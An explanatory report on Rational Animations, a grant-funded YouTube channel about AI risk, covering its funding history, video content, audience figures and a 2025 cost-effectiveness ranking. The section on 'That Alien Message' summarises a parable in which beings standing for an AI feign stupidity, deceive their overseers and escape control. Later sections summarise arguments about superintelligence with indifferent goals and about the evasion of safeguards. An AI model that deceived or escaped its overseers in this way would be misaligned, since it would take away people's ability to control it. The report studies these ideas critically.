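# Rational Animations: grant-funded YouTube videos on AI risk and what is known of their effect

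## The channel's start and its first grant, 2021

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel that publishes animated videos about AI risk, rationality and effective altruism. Its head scriptwriter, who posts online as "Writer", founded it in February 2021 with a girlfriend who did the animation. They began with general subjects such as cognitive biases, but AI has since become their main subject. The videos Writer posted between May and July 2025 cover how soon AI might automate all mental work, how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, and how AI might cause human extinction. Grantmakers connected with effective altruism have funded most of this work, giving more than $4 million by September 2025. The first known grant was $30,000 in April 2021.

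AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and AI safety is the work of preventing it. The usual worry is that developers will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably do what people want.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good per dollar or hour. Its members give to malaria charities and to campaigns against factory farming. Many also care about AI risk, often because they are longtermists, who think improving the far future is a key moral priority now. The rationality community, which overlaps with EA, grew up around LessWrong, a website where people discuss how to reason better and, very often, AI. Effective altruists have a similar site, the EA Forum, and many people use both.

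EA Funds collects donations, and small committees choose which grants to make with them. In 2021 it had four funds. Three paid for direct work on global health and development, animal welfare, and risks to humanity's future, the last through the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) paid for work that could multiply the effect of direct work, such as running events, spreading information or raising money for charities, as its managers explained in a public Q&A in June 2021. The EAIF and the LTFF, the two funds relevant to this report, were of similar size. According to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the EAIF made 26 grants worth $1,221,178 in the round that included Rational Animations, from 58 applications that passed an initial screening. Bergal's *Long-Term Future Fund* (2021) reports 27 LTFF grants since the previous November, worth $1,650,795.

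A channel that teaches people about AI risk could plausibly apply to either fund. The EAIF took longtermist projects if the applicant had chosen to apply there and the project either built infrastructure or spanned several causes. The published wording was ambiguous, but Jonas Vollmer, the head of EA Funds, confirmed this reading in the comments under the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) report. Some donors disliked the overlap, though the grants they argued about were for a policy centre, a philosophy thesis and a climate charity evaluator, not Rational Animations. An applicant's choice of fund also determined which managers would judge the project. In the same exchange, Max Daniel, one of the EAIF's managers, said he expected the managers of the two funds to disagree about a fair number of grants because so much depended on personal judgement.

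### What the founder promised

*Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021) presented the project on the EA Forum and LessWrong on 30 May 2021, about eight weeks after the fund's payout date. At that point Writer wrote and narrated the scripts, advertised the channel, answered subscribers and decided its direction, and the animator did everything else. The grant would cover the animator's equipment and six months of salary, a new narrator, and possibly paid advertising. Writer had already tried YouTube ads and found them disappointing, and hinted at more creative ideas that did not depend on advertisers. Both founders hoped to make a career of the project.

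The channel's aims, as stated in the post, were to bring ideas about rationality and EA to a broader audience, organise fundraisers and animate the two communities' ideas, including old LessWrong posts. The post does not mention AI.

Writer also set a limit on the outreach, under the heading "Eternal Septembers". The phrase comes from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, where new university students arrived every September and slowly learned its manners. In 1993, commercial internet providers began to send newcomers all year round, and the old users could no longer absorb them. Writer did not want to cause the same problem on LessWrong or the EA Forum. The channel would credit the authors it adapted and might link to their articles in a video's description, but it would never urge viewers to join the forums, and it would stop posting direct links to them if it became big. Writer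 asked readers to say if these rules were not conservative enough.

Writer's promise not to push viewers towards joining the forum was considerate, but it made the videos' effect harder to measure, a drawback nobody in the thread mentioned. The simplest evidence that outreach works is a count of the people who take the next step, and joining the forum was the most obvious one. Since Writer wouldn't be pushing viewers to join, a lack of new members would be little evidence that the videos had no effect.

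### The forum's objections

The reception was lukewarm at first. By the next morning Writer was asking why the post was getting so many downvotes when the comments seemed neutral to positive. (Its score later stood at 43.)

Nathan Barnard worried that EA's reputation would suffer if the public associated it closely with rationality, which he thought tended to make enemies. He pointed to an online forum devoted to mocking it. Another commenter, Linch, called the worry reasonable but "something of a lost cause". Writer answered that the most unreasonable critics should not dictate what people say, and that the channel would stand on its own, without being tied to EA or LessWrong as a brand. In a footnote, Writer partly retracted this, saying that it was too early to say and not true yet. Neel Nanda countered that he had come to EA through the rationality community and might not have done so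 otherwise.

The most detailed criticism came a week later from michaelchen, who had watched the animated videos. He admired the animation and enjoyed the videos on Bitcoin, the halo effect (crediting attractive people with other virtues) and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). But he thought the titles did not show what the videos had to do with rationality. He also thought the script of "If You Want to Find Truth You Need to Step Into Cringe" did not support its thesis that honest truth-seekers will at some point look embarrassing to most people. Its only evidence was the embarrassment of admitting to an obsession with Japanese culture, which he said was a truth about oneself and showed little about finding truths about the world. He cited an argument by Ben Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that broad outreach is hard to reverse because a bad first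 message can circulate for years and harm later efforts, a risk Todd called "lock-in". michaelchen did not accept much of Todd's essay, but he recommended that people inside and outside the two communities read each script before production. Writer thanked him and changed the titles of two videos, but did not address the suggestion about scripts in the reply.

Rational Animations later made a video based on William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and used it to correct some claims in its earlier video on longtermism.

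The channel still carried Minecraft videos that Writer had made as a teenager, including one of a working artificial neuron built from the game's circuit material. A commenter called MichaelA thought that they looked confusing and perhaps unprofessional next to the animations. He compared the channel to a company selling snack bars and phones on one website, where visitors who don't know the company will click away. Writer was stung, and called the neuron one of the coolest things they had ever made. The old videos had also brought in most of the channel's audience at the time, which was a practical reason to keep them. Writer considered hiding them for a while but disliked the idea, and predicted that they would soon sink to the bottom of the list anyway.

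All this is weak evidence about the channel. MichaelA said he had not watched the videos, and the worry about reputation was a forecast that nobody could check in 2021. michaelchen's complaint about the "cringe" script is the exception, because any viewer can compare the thesis with the argument for it.

### Shlegeris's case for $30,000

The EAIF had already decided by then. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the fund's committee, explained the reasons in the EA Infrastructure Fund report, published four days after Writer's post. His view probably counted for most of the decision. Michael Aird, who joined the fund as a guest manager after this round, said that the lead evaluator's vote had double weight, that usually only about two people voted, and that the lead's recommendation usually stood. He also guessed that evaluators spent about an hour per $10,000, which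 would mean about three hours for this grant if the same was true in the spring.

Shlegeris began with another channel. Robert Miles makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety research, and Shlegeris thought that they produced a lot of value in three ways:

- Some viewers hear about AI safety for the first time.
- Some who have already taken in five hours of material on the subject get a sixth, which he suspected was "pretty helpful" in getting people more involved.
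- People already engaged in the field find it easier to follow recent progress. He gave this as one of his main reasons for liking the 80,000 Hours podcast as well.

These claims concern quite different viewers. Reaching people who have never heard of AI safety takes a large audience, so view counts are at least a rough measure of success. A sixth hour of material could matter a great deal even if it reached only a few thousand people, provided a few of them changed careers. A video that helps researchers keep up might be worth making even for a tiny audience. Shlegeris did not say which effect he thought largest, or which he expected from Rational Animations. Writer's stated aim of a broader audience fits best with reaching people new to AI safety.

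He conceded that the new channel's videos were "nowhere near as well-made" as Miles's. He funded the channel because he thought the chance of improvement was large enough to make it worth the founders' time to keep trying for a while. He found them dedicated and enthusiastic, with a clear understanding of EA ideas, and could imagine them developing original perspectives. They seemed interested in feedback, which made him less worried that they would publish poor or harmful material. They also had a connection to someone who might be able to advise them on succeeding on YouTube.

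He thought the channel would most likely never produce much strong content. Even then, the founders would have learned video production, a skill other EA projects might use.

The reasoning makes sense for a small grant. In the EA Infrastructure Fund's June question session, Shlegeris said he expected more than half of the good he did through the fund to come from the best quarter of his grants. A grantmaker who believes this should accept many probable failures for the sake of a few large successes, provided that the failures are cheap and do no damage. But he also said there that he often turned down would-be researchers because he thought it unhealthy for EA to pay people "to flail around unsuccessfully". Presumably he judged the founders differently because they were open to feedback and what they would learn was valuable.

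The comparison with Miles is the weak part of the argument for the grant. Miles's channel was about AI safety, but none of the four animated videos that michaelchen discussed at the start of June was about AI, and Writer's post did not promise any that would be. The channel could have the effects used to justify the grant only if it changed its subject as well as improving its craft. It did later change its subject. Shlegeris also gave no figures for the value of Miles's videos, only his impression. This was normal for the fund, whose managers said that they relied mostly on qualitative judgement. Max Daniel could remember only one rough cost-effectiveness calculation from the whole round, for a children's book.

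### A renewal test based on quality

Shlegeris wrote that if the founders asked for more money, he would judge them mostly on whether the work seemed high-quality, "rather than e.g. based on the number of views or subscribers".

Such a test makes sense for a channel this young because six months of view counts depend heavily on luck and on YouTube's recommendations. A funder who pays for views also encourages whatever attracts them, and Writer had already said in a YouTube comment that defying social rules sometimes backfires but is very rewarding when it works. If Todd was right about lock-in, a bad video does more harm when it is popular. The test also suits the fallback argument for the grant, because better videos would be direct evidence that the founders were learning how to make them.

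A reviewer who watched the videos could catch an unsupported thesis, as michaelchen did, or a misreported estimate, and could judge whether the animation and narration were catching up with Miles's. But an excellent video would pass this test even if only two hundred people watched it, or if a million watched and forgot it, or if its whole audience already agreed with it. The test also can't detect any of the three benefits that Shlegeris credited to Miles, because each is a change in a viewer. High quality only makes such changes more likely.

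Shlegeris also named no reviewers and no standard for judging Rational Animations' videos, so the test amounted to his own opinion of them, or that of whoever handled the renewal. For a small German podcast in the same round, he planned to ask some German speakers to review the episodes. For a team supporting student groups, he planned to try to find out whether the people running those groups had found the team helpful, which comes much closer to measuring an effect.

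And it would apply only if the founders asked the EAIF for more. When a reader of the EA Infrastructure Fund report asked whether the managers would publish updates on how the grants had turned out, Michelle Hutchinson, another manager, replied that there were "no set plans yet". Aird said that grantees sent in progress reports but that he did not think the fund made heavy use of them. The fund described its next round of 42 grants in less detail, which Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) attributed to a lack of time in *May-August 2021*.

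In November 2021 a much larger funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended $285,000 for the channel's animation costs, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2021)*. The grant was meant to increase the number of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks, and nobody can tell from the videos alone whether it did.

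## Larger grants from new funders, 2021 to 2026

With that grant Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the channel's main funder. It chooses and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The other large donor was the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. These are the known public grants after the EAIF's first $30,000:

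| Date | Funder | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $285,000 | Two grants for animation costs |
| May 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $400,000 | Unclear how much the channel received or kept |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Animation costs, no period stated |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,980,355, later reduced to $1,495,355 | Animation costs over two years |

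The EAIF had paid for one animator's salary and equipment. By April 2025, the channel's profile text on vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) described it as a remote team of about 40 "artists, writers, and tech dorks". Most of that growth had probably happened by early 2024. If the $1 million grant lasted only the nine months until the next one, the channel was already spending about $1.3 million a year, compared with the roughly $1.5 million a year that the 2024 grant, as first announced, would have covered.

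### What Open Philanthropy wanted

The first of these grants came from a call for applications in which Open Philanthropy sought outreach projects to enlarge the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks. These are disasters that could harm people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophe caused by AI. In May 2023 Open Philanthropy placed its $1 million grant under the aim of "growing and empowering" that community. It has since renamed this area of its work "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

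This test differs from the one Shlegeris proposed for the EAIF, which was whether the videos were good, and it is stricter than counting views. A viewer helps to meet Open Philanthropy's aim only by acting on these risks, such as by changing careers or giving money, or by getting better at work they already do. But if $1 million of animation brought ten capable people into the field who would not otherwise have come, each would have cost $100,000, which a funder might reasonably consider cheap. Open Philanthropy has not published such a count for the channel or explained how it would make one.

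Open Philanthropy may also have influenced the videos' topics. Its descriptions of all the grants list AI and AI risk first, then rationality, effective altruism and "transformative technology", a term for inventions that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Writer's introduction of the channel in May 2021 did not mention AI, but six months later Open Philanthropy was paying for videos about it. Writer may already have been planning this, or may have shaped the application to fit the call. Either way, a channel about cognitive biases would have fitted the funder's aim only loosely.

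Open Philanthropy published very little of its reasoning. Its public account of the $1 million grant is two sentences (61 words) giving the amount, the subjects, the earlier support and the focus area. By comparison, Shlegeris wrote several paragraphs about a $30,000 grant. Open Philanthropy did not state in its grant descriptions how many videos it expected, who was supposed to watch them, or what the earlier money had achieved.

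Open Philanthropy's staff presumably thought the channel was doing well, because they recommended larger grants after seeing the results of $285,000 in funding. They first recommended three and a half times as much, and then an even larger sum. Both recommendations came after Open Philanthropy announced, when FTX collapsed in November 2022, that it would raise the bar for its giving. But the staff could have been impressed by the animation, by audience growth or by evidence that viewers had entered the field, and only the last would show that the grants were meeting their stated purpose.

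Open Philanthropy also paid Kurzgesagt, a German design studio whose animated science channel already had millions of subscribers. According to *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation*, Open Philanthropy agreed to pay the studio €2,413,800 ($2,649,936) over two years for videos on subjects relevant to effective altruism and humanity's long-run future. Kurzgesagt also planned to use the money to translate existing videos from English into other languages. Unlike Rational Animations' funding, this was a contract rather than a grant, and Open Philanthropy does not usually publish its contracts.

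As first announced, the 2024 grant to Rational Animations was about 12% larger than the Kurzgesagt contract. That makes more sense if the aim was recruitment than if it was simply to reach people, since Kurzgesagt could show a video to millions as soon as it was finished. But Kurzgesagt covers subjects from black holes to the immune system, so a viewer who becomes interested in AI risk there may wait a long time for another video about it, while Rational Animations could keep returning to the subject. The grant was later reduced to 56% of the size of the Kurzgesagt contract, so the comparison is less informative about what Open Philanthropy eventually spent.

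### The FTX money

FTX went bankrupt six months after the date of the Future Fund's grant. PYMNTS (2023), citing a Reuters investigation, reported that some of the fund's grantees never got money they had been promised, including a doctoral student who had to leave Cambridge. Others had been paid and were trying to give the money back.

Nobody has said publicly which of these, if either, happened to Rational Animations. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, counted the whole $400,000 as money the channel received. But they were adding up announced grants for a first estimate of its costs, and did not discuss whether FTX had paid in full or the channel had returned anything.

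The channel's known public funding up to May 2023 was $715,000 including the FTX grant, or $315,000 without it. Estimates of what the channel achieved per dollar in its first two years therefore depend heavily on whether the grant is counted.

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, which had no money in FTX, invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund support. One applicant's questions show that the form asked how much FTX had committed but not yet paid. Rational Animations may have applied, and it received a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy six months after the collapse. However, Open Philanthropy described that grant as following its own support from November 2021 and did not mention FTX.

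### Why the 2024 grant has two amounts

In May 2024 Open Philanthropy listed the latest grant as €2,740,000, or $2,980,355, over two years. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024) lists a grant with the same date and purpose at €1,370,000, or $1,495,355, with a note that the amount changed in January 2025.

The higher and lower figures are almost certainly for the same grant, which was cut in half about a year after it began. The lower euro figure is exactly half the higher one. The dollar figures differ by exactly $1,485,000, which looks like a rounded budget for a second yearly payment. The remaining $1,495,355 looks more like a sum that had already been converted and sent.

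The lower figure is the better one to use for what Open Philanthropy gave. Open Philanthropy's website still listed the original amount at some point in 2025, which is the main evidence against the lower figure, but the simplest explanation is that staff had not yet updated the listing. Abramovitch and Austin also used the lower figure. Their total of $2.785 million for Open Philanthropy is the sum of $285,000, $1 million and a rounded $1.5 million.

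The funder did not explain the cut. It might have lost confidence in the channel, the channel might have needed less money than expected, or another donor might have taken over the second year. Good Ventures still describes the smaller grant as lasting two years, which would mean about $750,000 a year, a steep drop for a team of about 40.

### More than $1 million from unknown sources

The channel's own figure is higher than the total of its public grants. Abramovitch and Austin added about 10% to the $3.185 million from Open Philanthropy and FTX to cover donors they had missed, which gave roughly $3.5 million. Rational Animations then told them that it had spent more and received more grants than this, for a total of $4,395,132.

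How much of that is missing from the public record depends on the 2024 grant and the FTX money. These totals include the EAIF's $30,000:

| Amount of the 2024 grant | FTX money | Public total | Compared with $4,395,132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Kept | $3,210,355 | $1,184,777 short |
| Lower | Not received, or returned | $2,810,355 | $1,584,777 short |
| Higher | Kept | $4,695,355 | $300,223 over |
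| Higher | Not received, or returned | $4,295,355 | $99,777 short |

The last row, in which Open Philanthropy paid the full grant and the FTX money was lost, comes closest. But it would mean that Open Philanthropy paid $1,485,000 that Good Ventures had already removed from its listing. The close match is also weak evidence, because there are four combinations to choose from and some smaller donors are bound to be missing. The third row is also possible if part of a two-year grant had still not arrived by September 2025, but it has the same problem with the revised listing.

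The first two rows fit the funders' records better. If they are right, between $1.2 million and $1.6 million, at least a quarter of all the money the channel received, came from sources that are not public. If another donor replaced the second year of the Open Philanthropy grant, that would account for most of this money and explain how the channel kept such a large team in 2025 after losing half of its biggest grant.

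Some of the difference might not be grants. Abramovitch and Austin's description leaves it slightly unclear whether the channel received or spent $4,395,132. The channel sells animation and writing services, so if the figure is spending, income from clients could have covered part of it. The channel has also worked with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI development. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes videos about AI safety, mentioned the collaboration in a comment on Abramovitch and Austin's post but didn't say whether ControlAI paid for it.

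### Did the Long-Term Future Fund contribute?

The LTFF may have provided some of the missing money, since it did fund videos about AI safety. Abramovitch and Austin found that it had given Robert Miles around $300,000 over three years, though some of this went to his other projects. The EAIF could also refer applications to the LTFF. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, described an anonymous LTFF grant of $44,552 that the EAIF had referred to them. It was for a few people working on AI safety infrastructure and operations, which does not seem to describe an animation channel.

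No LTFF grant to Rational Animations is known, but the fund's public reports cannot rule one out. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced in *July 2021* that grantees could now choose whether to have a public report. In the following round, two grantees asked the fund to leave them out, and several others stayed anonymous. The managers also referred two applications, totaling $110,000, to private funders, so a channel could get money that way without appearing as an LTFF grantee. The most thorough check would be to search EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which covers 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025, but an anonymous grant might be missing from that too.

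The LTFF's grants were probably too small to explain much of the gap. In the second half of 2021 it gave about $2.1 million to 34 grantees, an average of about $60,000 each. A grant of that size would cover about a twentieth of the missing $1.2 million. To account for much of the rest, the fund would have had to support the channel many times, or make it one of its largest grantees, without anyone mentioning it in public. EA Funds has since replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, as it announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

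No public grant to Rational Animations after February 2024 is known. The February 2024 grant would have run out in early 2026 even on its original terms, and the channel has not said publicly who has paid for its work since.

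## The AI-risk videos and their audience, 2021 to 2026

The channel moved to AI gradually. After the first videos on Bitcoin and cognitive biases came explainers about humanity's long-run future. One covered "grabby aliens", a theory of why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. Another, mostly by Matthew Barnett, was about the chance that this century brings either enormous change or extinction. In June 2023 Writer described AI safety as becoming the highest-priority topic, in a hiring notice titled *Rational Animations is looking for an AI Safety scriptwriter* (Writer, 2023). The videos that Writer and colleagues posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong show the change:

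| Period | Videos | About AI safety | Some of the other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 8 | 3 | Extreme poverty, forecasting, mind uploading |
| 2024 | 8 | 4 | Charter cities, deaths from diarrhoea |
| January to July 2025 | 6 | 5 | Knowledge that is dangerous to have |

The 2024 split comes from the channel itself, and the splits for other years are based on the videos' titles. Most of these videos are about AI systems that pursue their own goals. Rational Animations' *AI could be a tool for global control* (December 2025) instead covers deliberate misuse, the concentration of power and accidents.

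Until mid-2023 Writer chose topics using a spreadsheet of guesses about each one's impact, popularity and, for existing texts, ease of adaptation. So popularity affected what the channel made, even though Shlegeris had said he would mostly ignore it in judging a renewal. In mid-2023 Writer began listing AI safety topics in order of priority, because some of them build on others.

### From two people to about 40

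Writer is Emanuele Ascani, who founded the channel with Michela Biancini. Ascani gave both names in *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit*, where he advertised for board members. The two worked alone at first. By June 2023 the animation team was growing, but only two writers were consistently active, and Ascani was the only one of them working on AI safety. In its hiring notice, the channel offered scriptwriters $50 to $150 an hour, with a ten-hour weekly limit at the top rate. It also sought someone to run its online communities with two artists and a moderator.

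In March 2024 the studio began to sell its skills to others. *Rational Animations offers animation production and writing services* (Writer, 2024) lists the stages of the work:

- writing
- storyboarding, which means sketching the shots in order
- visual development, which settles how characters and places look
- animation
- editing and compositing, which combines the separate layers into finished shots

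Writer says scripts and storyboards go through several rounds of feedback. In October 2023 the channel offered a bounty for comments on a screenplay about AI risk, similar to what michaelchen had recommended two years earlier. Robert Miles became the narrator. Shlegeris had used Miles's own channel as the model.

Many scripts adapt essays and stories from LessWrong. The channel used two of them, "Sorting Pebbles" and "The Power of Intelligence", word for word. It changed some passages of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", mainly because the original refers to other articles, and the author approved the changes. Writer has also invited every AI safety organisation to send short texts that the studio could animate. These sources give the channel expert material, but the people who supply the arguments already agree with them.

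### *That Alien Message*

Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024) adapts a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, changed the text a good deal, and Yudkowsky reviewed the result.

Frost describes a world like ours but with cleverer people, where one person in a thousand is as clever as Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, exactly one every 1.005 seconds. Within hours people suspect they are receiving a picture, row by row. It takes a month and a half to arrive and contains about four million bits, each showing whether a star became brighter or dimmer. Another picture follows every ten years. By the fifth, physicists can roughly predict what the picture will show, because they have worked out most of the physics of another universe.

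Frost argues that so little data could be enough. Each bit can at most halve a person's uncertainty, so sixteen million bits allow an enormous amount of learning in principle. The physicists do not get near that limit, but they assume that the other universe follows simple laws and spend forty years looking for the simplest explanation.

Over the next thousand years, people discover that the senders are five-dimensional creatures, and estimate that the brightest are about as clever as average college students. The creatures are running the people's universe as a simulation and could turn it off, so the people pretend to be stupid. They get the creatures to connect them to the creatures' internet, where they learn the creatures' biology and send emails that trick them into making proteins that assemble into tiny machines. The creatures never suspect anything. They are very slow, with ten years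 passing inside the simulation for each recorded frame of their movement, so the preparation takes a million years for the people and about three hours for the creatures.

The humans in the story stand for an AI and the dim creatures stand for us, so the viewer has been on the AI's side throughout. Frost's script, which the channel published with *That Alien Message* on LessWrong, never mentions AI. One reader there wrote that they assumed it was about AI risk, but a newcomer could easily enjoy the story without realizing this.

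The published script also includes notes for the artists. In one, somebody arranges the string of signals in rows of different lengths until the pattern looks less noisy. In another, jittery static smooths out into gradients. Viewers can thus watch the decoding, which is the hardest part to follow in prose.

On the EA Forum, the commenter titotal thought *That Alien Message* was a fun story but a very bad analogy. Titotal argued that the people in the story have a whole universe to compute and run experiments in, while a real AI has only the computers people give it, at least until it has taken over part of the world. Titotal also argued that nobody could work out how five-dimensional creatures reproduce from a video of them handling a rock, because too many explanations would fit, and that a real AI would arrive after many weaker ones, whose misbehaviour might have made people wary.

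These are good objections to the story as a forecast. There is an upper limit on what can be learned from one bit of data, but reaching even a small part of that limit might take more computing power than anyone has. Another commenter agreed that the analogy was poor but defended the story as a fairly reasonable way to see why a vastly superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous. This weaker claim leaves open how likely such an AI is and how suddenly it would appear.

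### *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?*

This video, from May 2025, makes its case openly. Frost wrote it with Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, adapting points from an online text called *The Compendium*. The full script is in *RA x ControlAI video* (Writer, 2025). At the end the narrator thanks ControlAI for the support that made the video possible, which suggests that it paid at least part of the cost. The argument has six steps:

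1. AI has improved steadily since 2019, when a leading model could answer short factual questions. If this continues, it will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Frost and Miotti define as AI able to do anything a person could do on a computer.
2. People do AI research on computers, so an AGI could do it too. Each generation of AI would build a better one, and progress would speed up.
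3. The result would be superintelligence, AI more capable than all of humanity together. Its developers could run millions of copies, which would work much faster than people and share every improvement.
4. Improvement would stop only at the limits set by physics, and present technology is nowhere near them.
5. Nobody knows how to make such systems want what people want. Builders who find an ant hill on the site of a skyscraper destroy it without hating ants, and a superintelligence might treat people the same way.
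6. People should therefore stop or slow down until they have the institutions and the science to stay in control.

Frost and Miotti also answer two objections to the first step. One is that AI does not really think, and they reply that only its performance matters, as in chess. The other is that progress will hit a wall, and they reply that people have wrongly predicted this for years. That record is real evidence, but it is stronger evidence about the next few years than about the "incomprehensible machine gods" at the top of the graph.

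The argument depends most on its fifth step. One LessWrong commenter argued that an AI trained on human writing would pick up human concerns, and that the greater danger was a person deliberately using it to do harm. Another answered with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If that is right, an indifferent superintelligence is possible, but Frost and Miotti make the stronger claim that extinction is the "default path". Their main support is that people can still get around the safeguards on current systems and cannot see most of how those systems make choices.

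The animation keeps returning to one line on a graph, zooming in on each stage and then out again. This makes the structure easy to see. But one viewer who loved the video thought the timeline, which restarts about four times, might confuse people new to the arguments.

The artists also put the universal approximation theorem on screen while the narrator says that a large enough AI should be able to do any intellectual task. The theorem, which is roughly that a big enough neural network can imitate any continuous function as closely as one likes, does not support the argument. Commenters pointed out that polynomials can do the same, and that the theorem does not show that training will produce a network that handles new cases. Writer later accepted this and called it an honest mistake, though the script's main author had disagreed. Writer also admitted an error in the line that the founders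 of every top AI company had warned of extinction. The team had written it before the Chinese company DeepSeek became a top lab, and had not updated it.

The video ends by asking viewers to join ControlAI. In 2021 Writer had promised not to push people towards the forums, but the 2023 hiring notice announced "many more calls to action". A commenter who helps run LessWrong disliked the ending because viewers who trusted the channel might later feel used if ControlAI campaigned in bad faith. Writer agreed that general advice on what to do would probably have aged better. The request does have an advantage over general advice because someone can count how many viewers follow it.

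### Subscribers and views

| Date | Subscribers | Total views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Over 150,000 | Not given | *Rational Animations is looking for an AI Safety scriptwriter* |
| 21 April 2025 | 351,000 | 22.9 million | vidIQ |
| Undated, by June 2026 | 450,000 | 32 million | Ascani |
| 17 August 2026 | 470,000 | 34.2 million | OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* (2026) |

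The channel's own figures agree well with those of the two outside counters. Views averaged about 23,000 a day between April 2025 and August 2026, up from roughly 10,000 a day in the month before that period.

The total overstates the audience for the grant-funded videos, though. The channel's most-viewed video, "epic conway's game of life", is one of Writer's teenage uploads, and its 5.5 million views make up 16% of the channel's total. The video shows patterns from a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. Users of the website MetaFilter discussed it in *Epic Conway's Game of Life* (2013), more than seven years before Rational Animations began.

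Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical videos, account for another 27%, or about 9.2 million views. Writer had wanted them for AI news, which the long videos were too slow to cover. Excluding the Shorts and the Conway video leaves about 19.5 million views for long videos, or 57% of the total. A few of those views come from other old uploads.

It is unclear how much of the recent growth came from Shorts. vidIQ listed 46 videos in April 2025 and OutlierKit listed 118 sixteen months later, an increase too large to be long videos alone. But vidIQ may have left out Shorts that already existed. If all 9.2 million Shorts views had come after April 2025, daily views of long videos would have fallen by more than half, which seems unlikely given how well some new long videos did.

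A typical recent video has about 244,000 views. Two had many more by August 2026. "Do they know that we know that they know?", a puzzle about shared knowledge, had 659,000, and "What a 100-year-old horse teaches us about AI" had 456,000. Together they account for only about 3% of the channel's total views. Some older videos had passed a million by June 2023, but no other video has nearly as many views as the Conway video.

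No public count separates the AI videos' views from the rest. OutlierKit sorted 48 videos by subject and put 16 under AI safety and 7 under parables, some of which are also about AI. If these videos drew average audiences, the long AI videos would have between 6 and 10 million views in total. This is a rough guess, partly because an AI wrote OutlierKit's commentary, including its claim that the channel has no Shorts.

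The same commentary describes the viewers as mostly young men already deeply involved in the rationality and EA communities. This description is based on the videos' subjects and on similar channels, so it is poor evidence of who watches. With 470,000 subscribers, the channel must reach many people outside those communities. A teacher who endorsed the channel in the 2023 hiring notice had assigned many of its videos to students in a class on the psychology of effective altruism.

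### What the team has said about its results

Rational Animations does not seem to have published a full review of its performance. Its frankest self-assessment is an apology that Writer posted in January 2025 alongside a video on AI systems that learn the wrong goal in training. Writer had wanted to make more technical AI safety videos in 2024, including some on new research. The team made four AI safety videos that year, two of them stories and two explaining older papers. Writer blamed slow production and promised to reorganise the work to make more videos on the same budget.

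Output rose in 2025, when Writer posted four AI videos between 2 May and 19 July, as many as in all of 2024. The 2023 hiring notice had set a more ambitious goal than producing videos. Viewers would move from the videos to the channel's Discord server, where a community manager would help the keenest study AI safety through book clubs and weekly meetings. The number of people who completed such a course would be much better evidence for Open Philanthropy's purposes than a view count, but no such figure is public.

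The board is also responsible for reviewing performance. When Ascani advertised for new members, all three existing members were employees, and two were the founders, who are a couple. Ascani called this "not ideal" in the advertisement and sought at least two independent members.

An EA Forum user advised the channel to build its brand around a single face or voice, hide or remake the old videos that Miles had not narrated, and drop the cartoon dogs and cats. Of the past year's eight videos, the five most viewed had no dogs or cats in their thumbnails, and the three least viewed did.

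If thumbnails made no difference, the three videos with animal thumbnails would come last by chance only one time in 56. But the user may have formed the theory after noticing the pattern, and the videos also differed in subject. Showing different viewers different thumbnails for the same video, as the user also suggested, would settle the question. The channel is not known to have replied publicly.

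## The 2025 cost-effectiveness ranking and the replies to it

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen ranked Rational Animations and similar channels by what they had achieved per dollar, and Rational Animations came eighth. Abramovitch, who wrote the analysis, called it early work on a "GiveWell for AI safety". GiveWell is a charity evaluator that publishes estimates of how much good each charity does with a donation. Abramovitch began with YouTube because its figures were the easiest to get. Chen is from Manifund, which funds AI safety videos, and Abramovitch makes some of its grants.

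### The formula

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), and the ranking depends on how many of these a channel gets for each dollar:

QAVM per dollar = (views × video length × watch-through rate × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Abramovitch chose the other three himself, and invited readers to copy his spreadsheet and put in their own values:

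- Audience is how much it matters that these particular people are watching. A random member of the world's population scores 1, and most channels should score between 1 and 10. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
- Fidelity is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average Robert Miles video. If two minutes of a video are worth one minute of Miles, it scores 0.5.
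- Alignment is how far the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from −1 to 1. Someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give the second message 0.5.

Abramovitch wrote a script to collect the views and length of every video on a channel. He assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video, a figure based on conversations with creators, unless a creator sent him real viewing data. He used the 33% estimate for Rational Animations. He counted unpaid work as a cost, at the creators' market rate, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. For Rational Animations, he used the cost figure the channel had given him, $4,395,132.

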